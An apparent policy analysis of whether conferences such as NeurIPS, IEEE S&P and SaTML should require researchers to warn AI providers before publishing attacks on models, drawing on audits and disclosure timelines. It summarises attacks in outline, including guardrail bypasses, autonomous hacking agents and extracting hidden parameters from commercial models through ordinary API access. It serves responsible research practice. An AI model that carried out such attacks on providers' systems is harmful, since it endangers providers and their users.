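The sentence on disclosure is worded more weakly than other parts of the code. Authors "must" pay the minimum wage and respect dataset licences, and NeurIPS refuses research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. The sentence on disclosure uses "should" and appears among measures for reducing harm, which NeurIPS introduces as proposals. However, NeurIPS reserves the right to reject work that violates the code, and it doesn't exempt this sentence. A program chair could probably cite it against authors who had ignored a vendor's reporting procedure, but the authors could reasonably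 reply that "should" left the decision to them.

The rule also depends on the system owner having a suitable procedure. If a company has none, authors have nothing to follow. If the procedure forbids publication without the company's consent, following it could let the company veto the paper. IEEE S&P avoids this by setting its own date for notification. The NeurIPS rule also leaves unclear whether a guardrail bypass counts as a "security vulnerability".

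| | NeurIPS 2026 | IEEE S&P 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| What authors must write | A checklist. They should consider negative impacts but need no separate section. | An "Ethics Considerations" field, where "None" is a permitted answer |
| Who reviews the ethics | Separately recruited ethics reviewers, for flagged papers | An REC drawn from the PC, for flagged papers |
| Who decides | The program chairs, for rejection on ethical grounds | The PC chairs |
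| Disclosure to the vendor | Authors "should" follow the system owner's procedures. | Required, and strongly recommended before submission |
| Deadline for disclosure | None | The rebuttal deadline, with extensions only in exceptional situations |
| Penalty | Desk rejection for a missing checklist. For violating the code, possible rejection, loss of publication status, a report to the authors' institutions or sanctions at future conferences. | Possible rejection for missing disclosure |

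The penalties NeurIPS lists are severe, but reviewers would find its disclosure rule harder to apply than a fixed deadline. They would have to find out what procedure the vendor has and then decide whether the authors had a good enough reason not to follow it. NeurIPS also accepts papers already posted as preprints, so an attack may be public before any reviewer can ask about it.

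## Requiring disclosure before publishing attacks on AI models

Most proposals for warning AI providers before publishing an attack are advice to authors, and few are addressed to conferences, which could reject a paper whose authors gave no warning.

### Advice to authors and rules for conferences

Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) give the most definite timetable, in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*. They say researchers who attack language models should contact the affected parties 60 to 90 days before publication and report in the paper that they did so. Authors who can't do this should try to warn others at risk, consider whether to publish at all, and explain their reasoning. Lent and colleagues set no penalty for authors who don't follow these steps.

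*Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (Cranor, Hazelwood and colleagues, 2024) suggests that conferences in all fields of computing recommend or require a disclosure plan where papers may reveal flaws in existing products. Authors who decide against disclosure would explain why and describe what else they are doing to reduce harm. The report sets no timetable of its own, but it cites the 45 to 90 days that IEEE S&P then used.

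In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2026) want conferences to go beyond disclosure. They studied papers on autonomous hacking agents, which are AI systems that break into computers with little human direction. Authors can satisfy most current ethics rules by describing possible harms, so Happe and Cito want conferences to ask how authors will release their code and how defenders can protect themselves. In their checklist for authors, they add that anyone who bypasses a model's guardrails should tell its provider.

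In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) address how to file a report. They repeat the complaint, made in a 2025 paper also led by Longpre, that reporting flaws in AI is neither streamlined nor consistent between organisations. They offer an open-source form that can send one report to several developers and coordinating bodies. They don't propose a conference rule, but one would be easier to follow if a form like this were widely used.

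The IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML) lists new attacks on machine learning among its main topics, but its 2023 and 2025 calls for papers didn't require disclosure or an ethics statement. In both calls, SaTML said that authors may tell vendors about vulnerabilities while a paper is under review. This only clarifies that contacting a vendor doesn't break the rules on anonymous review.

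A paper describing an attack on an AI model may face stricter rules at a security conference than at a machine learning conference. For 2027, USENIX Security accepts work on guardrail bypasses and model stealing if it is relevant to systems security. The IEEE S&P disclosure rule covers "any other kind of vulnerability in deployed systems", which is broad enough to include AI models. An author who dislikes these rules can submit to a machine learning conference instead.

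Written rules may matter less than what a research community expects. *On the Mismatch of Disclosure Practices in Security and Privacy Research* (Koch, Hartung et al., 2026) compared papers from ten security and privacy conferences. Of 23 papers that looked for security flaws, 16 reported telling those responsible, compared with four of 19 papers that looked for privacy violations. Yet most of the conferences' calls for papers set no specific disclosure requirement. The samples are small, but they suggest that security researchers disclose largely because their reviewers and colleagues expect it. Koch and colleagues doubt that the argument for disclosure in security research fully applies to privacy research, and they leave open whether privacy researchers should adopt the practice.

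### What authors report

Lent and colleagues examined 80 peer-reviewed papers on language model security, published between 2019 and 2024. They read the sections where authors would normally mention disclosure, then searched for words such as "contact" and "company". They found no statement in any paper that its authors had notified a vendor, and no discussion of ethics in 41 of the papers.

The count of zero is weaker evidence of poor practice than it looks, because many of the papers attacked models that the researchers had trained themselves, or older ones such as BERT and RoBERTa, which anyone can download. The sample also includes papers whose main contribution is a defence. Some researchers did work with proprietary models, including OpenAI's, and did not mention disclosure. But Lent and colleagues do not say how many cases called for a report, so nobody can calculate a compliance rate.

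Happe and Cito's sample is closer to the cases a disclosure rule would cover. They audited 54 papers from 2023 to 2026, including preprints, each of which presented a working hacking agent. Of the papers, 57% recognised the work's dual use, but only 15% reported a concrete measure against misuse, such as restricting access to the code or giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. By contrast, 91% described precautions that protected the experiment itself, such as running the agent in an isolated network.

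Nine of the 54 papers reported bypassing a model's guardrails, and none of the nine mentioned telling the provider. Researchers on three other papers contacted providers about dangerous capabilities they had observed. The one paper that found a new flaw in conventional software reported it to the vendor. Happe and Cito infer that researchers treat a bypass as a by-product rather than a finding worth reporting. That is plausible, although bypasses of this kind go back to the field's earliest papers, and some of the nine might already have been known to providers.

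Both audits, like the counts of ethics discussions in security papers, record only what authors wrote and cannot measure harm. A researcher may have emailed a provider without mentioning it in the paper, perhaps because no conference asked. But the audits show that a reviewer reading these papers could not have told whether the provider knew about the attack.

### The model-stealing paper of 2024

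*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) is the best example of disclosure working for an AI model. The paper showed that a customer with ordinary access to certain commercial models could recover part of the models' hidden parameters. For two of OpenAI's smaller models, this cost less than $20.

They told every service they knew to be vulnerable. They also told several popular services that were not, because a variant of the attack might work on them. They got OpenAI's approval before extracting parameters from its models, confirmed the results with the company and then deleted the data. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs, the interfaces through which customers' programs use the models, to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. The paper appeared online in March 2024 and at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) later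 that year. According to Lent and colleagues, it was released after OpenAI responded. The disclosure statement gives no dates, so it doesn't show other authors how long the companies needed.

The circumstances were unusually good for disclosure. Nine of the 14 authors worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI, so they had colleagues at both companies that changed their products. The companies could also respond by changing the API, without retraining a model. A doctoral student who had no contacts at a provider and reported a weakness in how a model was trained could expect a slower and less complete response.

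Another paper from the same year, *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024), is a more modest example. It describes making cheap copies of commercial embedding models, which convert text into numbers that a computer can compare. The team told Cohere and OpenAI "over one month" before posting the work, and made the copies and training code available only to researchers who asked. The ethics statement doesn't mention a response from either company. The notice would meet a 45-day rule only if "over" meant at least two more weeks.

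### Where AI models differ from software

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) explains why publishing software flaws is usually beneficial. Vendors can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and users receive the patch automatically. Attackers may also find the same flaw independently.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI research often lacks these advantages. In one example, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's reliance on voices to recognise each other, which no company can patch. Software that detects fake speech might help, but attackers can train their systems to evade it, and using it widely could mean monitoring ordinary calls. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases,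 and more often than in computer security.

They were writing about the misuse of AI in general, prompted by OpenAI's decision in 2019 to delay the release of its text generator GPT-2. By their criteria, a guardrail bypass on a hosted model, which runs only on the provider's computers, is a mixed case. The provider can change the model for every user at once, as it could a website, but it may have no complete fix. Their argument gives authors reason to doubt that an attack becomes safe to publish just because 90 days have passed, but no reason to skip the private report.

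Lent and colleagues describe the same difficulty for providers. A flaw may come from the way a model was trained, and retraining can be prohibitively expensive. They cite LAION-5B, a public set of images in which researchers found child sexual abuse material. Its creators took it offline, but companies that had already trained models on it had to choose between retraining and accepting the risk. A private warning is still useful because the provider can decide what to do before attackers read the paper. Happe and Cito suggest that providers can also screen requests or restrict who may use a capability. A disclosure window for AI models therefore has to end on a fixed date, because waiting for a full repair could block some papers indefinitely.

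A disclosure requirement is harder to apply to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The developer can correct the next version but can't recall the copies already in use, and may no longer maintain the model. Lent and colleagues still recommend making a reasonable effort to notify the developer, by writing to them or opening an issue on the platform that hosts the model. They add that users can generally replace one language model with another fairly easily. But most users won't know they have a reason to switch until someone publishes the flaw. A long delay may therefore leave more users of an open-weight model uninformed than it protects.

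One attack can also work on many providers' models. Longpre and colleagues examined 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, or which channel to use for a given flaw. The reporting forms had between seven and 53 fields and used different categories. Google, for instance, accepts reports of three of its four types of prompt attack through its vulnerability programme and directs reports of the fourth elsewhere. Recipients do not by default pass reports on to other organisations, so the researcher has to find and notify every affected provider.

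A shared form would reduce this work, and Longpre and colleagues developed one with input from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. But the form would not determine when the paper may appear if one provider responds in a week and another asks for six months, so a conference would have to set one date for all providers.

Some vendors ignore reports or try to suppress them. Security researchers respond to silence by setting a deadline for publication. Koch and colleagues explain that a vendor can't simply ignore a flaw it knows will become public. The deadline stops being effective if researchers also need the vendor's consent to publish, as they might under the NeurIPS rule.

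Deadlines do little to protect researchers from legal threats. Lent and colleagues point out that US protection for good-faith security research comes from a Department of Justice prosecution guideline, not a law. Researchers who fear a company's reaction could report anonymously, but only three of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues examined allow it. They could also report through a coordinating body such as CERT at Carnegie Mellon University, which accepts anonymous reports. A fair conference rule would count a report to such a body as disclosure.

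The number of reports may be the most awkward problem, because machine learning researchers are expected to test their methods on many models. Lent and colleagues argue that disclosure depends on personal contact between researcher and company, so it can't grow as fast as the number of reports. Longpre and colleagues are more optimistic about standard, machine-readable reports, although these save more work for the sender than for the company that has to investigate. A conference could limit the load by requiring reports only for attacks that are new and work on a product in use. Reviewers would then have to decide what counts as new, which they already do when they judge a paper's contribution.

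Early disclosure may matter more in machine learning because reviewers who work for AI companies could easily face a dilemma that Lent and colleagues recall from the security literature. In it, a reviewer finds that an anonymous manuscript reveals a severe flaw in software made by the reviewer's own employer. Warning the employer would protect users but break the confidentiality of peer review. The dilemma does not arise if the authors have told the company before submitting.

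### Disclosure windows on the SaTML 2026 calendar

Preprints are a bigger problem for a disclosure rule than any of these objections, as the schedule for IEEE SaTML 2026 shows. Submissions were due on 24 September 2025 for the conference, held in Munich from 23 to 25 March 2026. According to an unofficial copy of the conference's website, *4th IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, authors and reviewers could exchange messages from 19 November to 3 December 2025, and decisions followed on 10 December. In 2025, SaTML required final versions within a month of acceptance and published them immediately. Under the same rules, the 2026 papers would have appeared by about 10 January.

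Suppose a team finds a new attack on a hosted model. It submits the paper on the day of the deadline and posts a preprint a week later, on 1 October. The earlier the team reports the attack to the provider, the more time the provider has to respond before the preprint appears.

| | Report on 3 July | Report on 24 September (submission) | Report on 3 December (end of discussion) |
|---|---|---|---|
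| 45-day window ends | 17 August | 8 November | 17 January |
| 90-day window ends | 1 October | 23 December | 3 March |
| Notice before the preprint | 90 days | 7 days | None; the preprint has been public for 63 days |
| Notice before publication by the conference | 191 days | 108 days | 38 days |

Without the preprint, the conference could enforce either window. If the authors reported the attack at submission, the provider would have more than 90 days before the paper came out. If they reported it on the last day of discussion, which is roughly what the IEEE S&P deadline permits, the provider would have only 38 days. But SaTML could delay publication until 3 March, and the authors could still present the paper three weeks later.

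Because of the preprint, the same rules would protect almost nobody. A team that reported the attack to the provider at submission would have met a requirement to disclose before review, but the provider would have had only one week before the attack became public. Reviewers could not question the authors until 19 November, when the attack had been public for 49 days. They could still reject the paper, but that would not make the attack secret again.

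A conference could instead count the window back from the first public version, whether that is a preprint, a talk or the final paper. A team posting a preprint on 1 October would have to report the attack by 17 August to give 45 days' notice, or by 3 July to give 90. Authors would state the dates of their report and any preprint when they submit. Checking those dates takes care under anonymous review. IEEE S&P, for example, tells authors to leave full CVE identifiers (the public catalogue numbers of software flaws) out of submissions because they could reveal who wrote the paper. The chairs could check the correspondence about the report themselves and tell reviewers only whether the dates are right.

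A disclosure rule would work mainly by deterrence, and only on people who want to publish at the conference. A team content with a preprint can still publish an attack the day it finds it. Cranor and colleagues describe preprint archives as a "work in progress" on responsible research, because the archives lack the oversight that conferences and journals provide.
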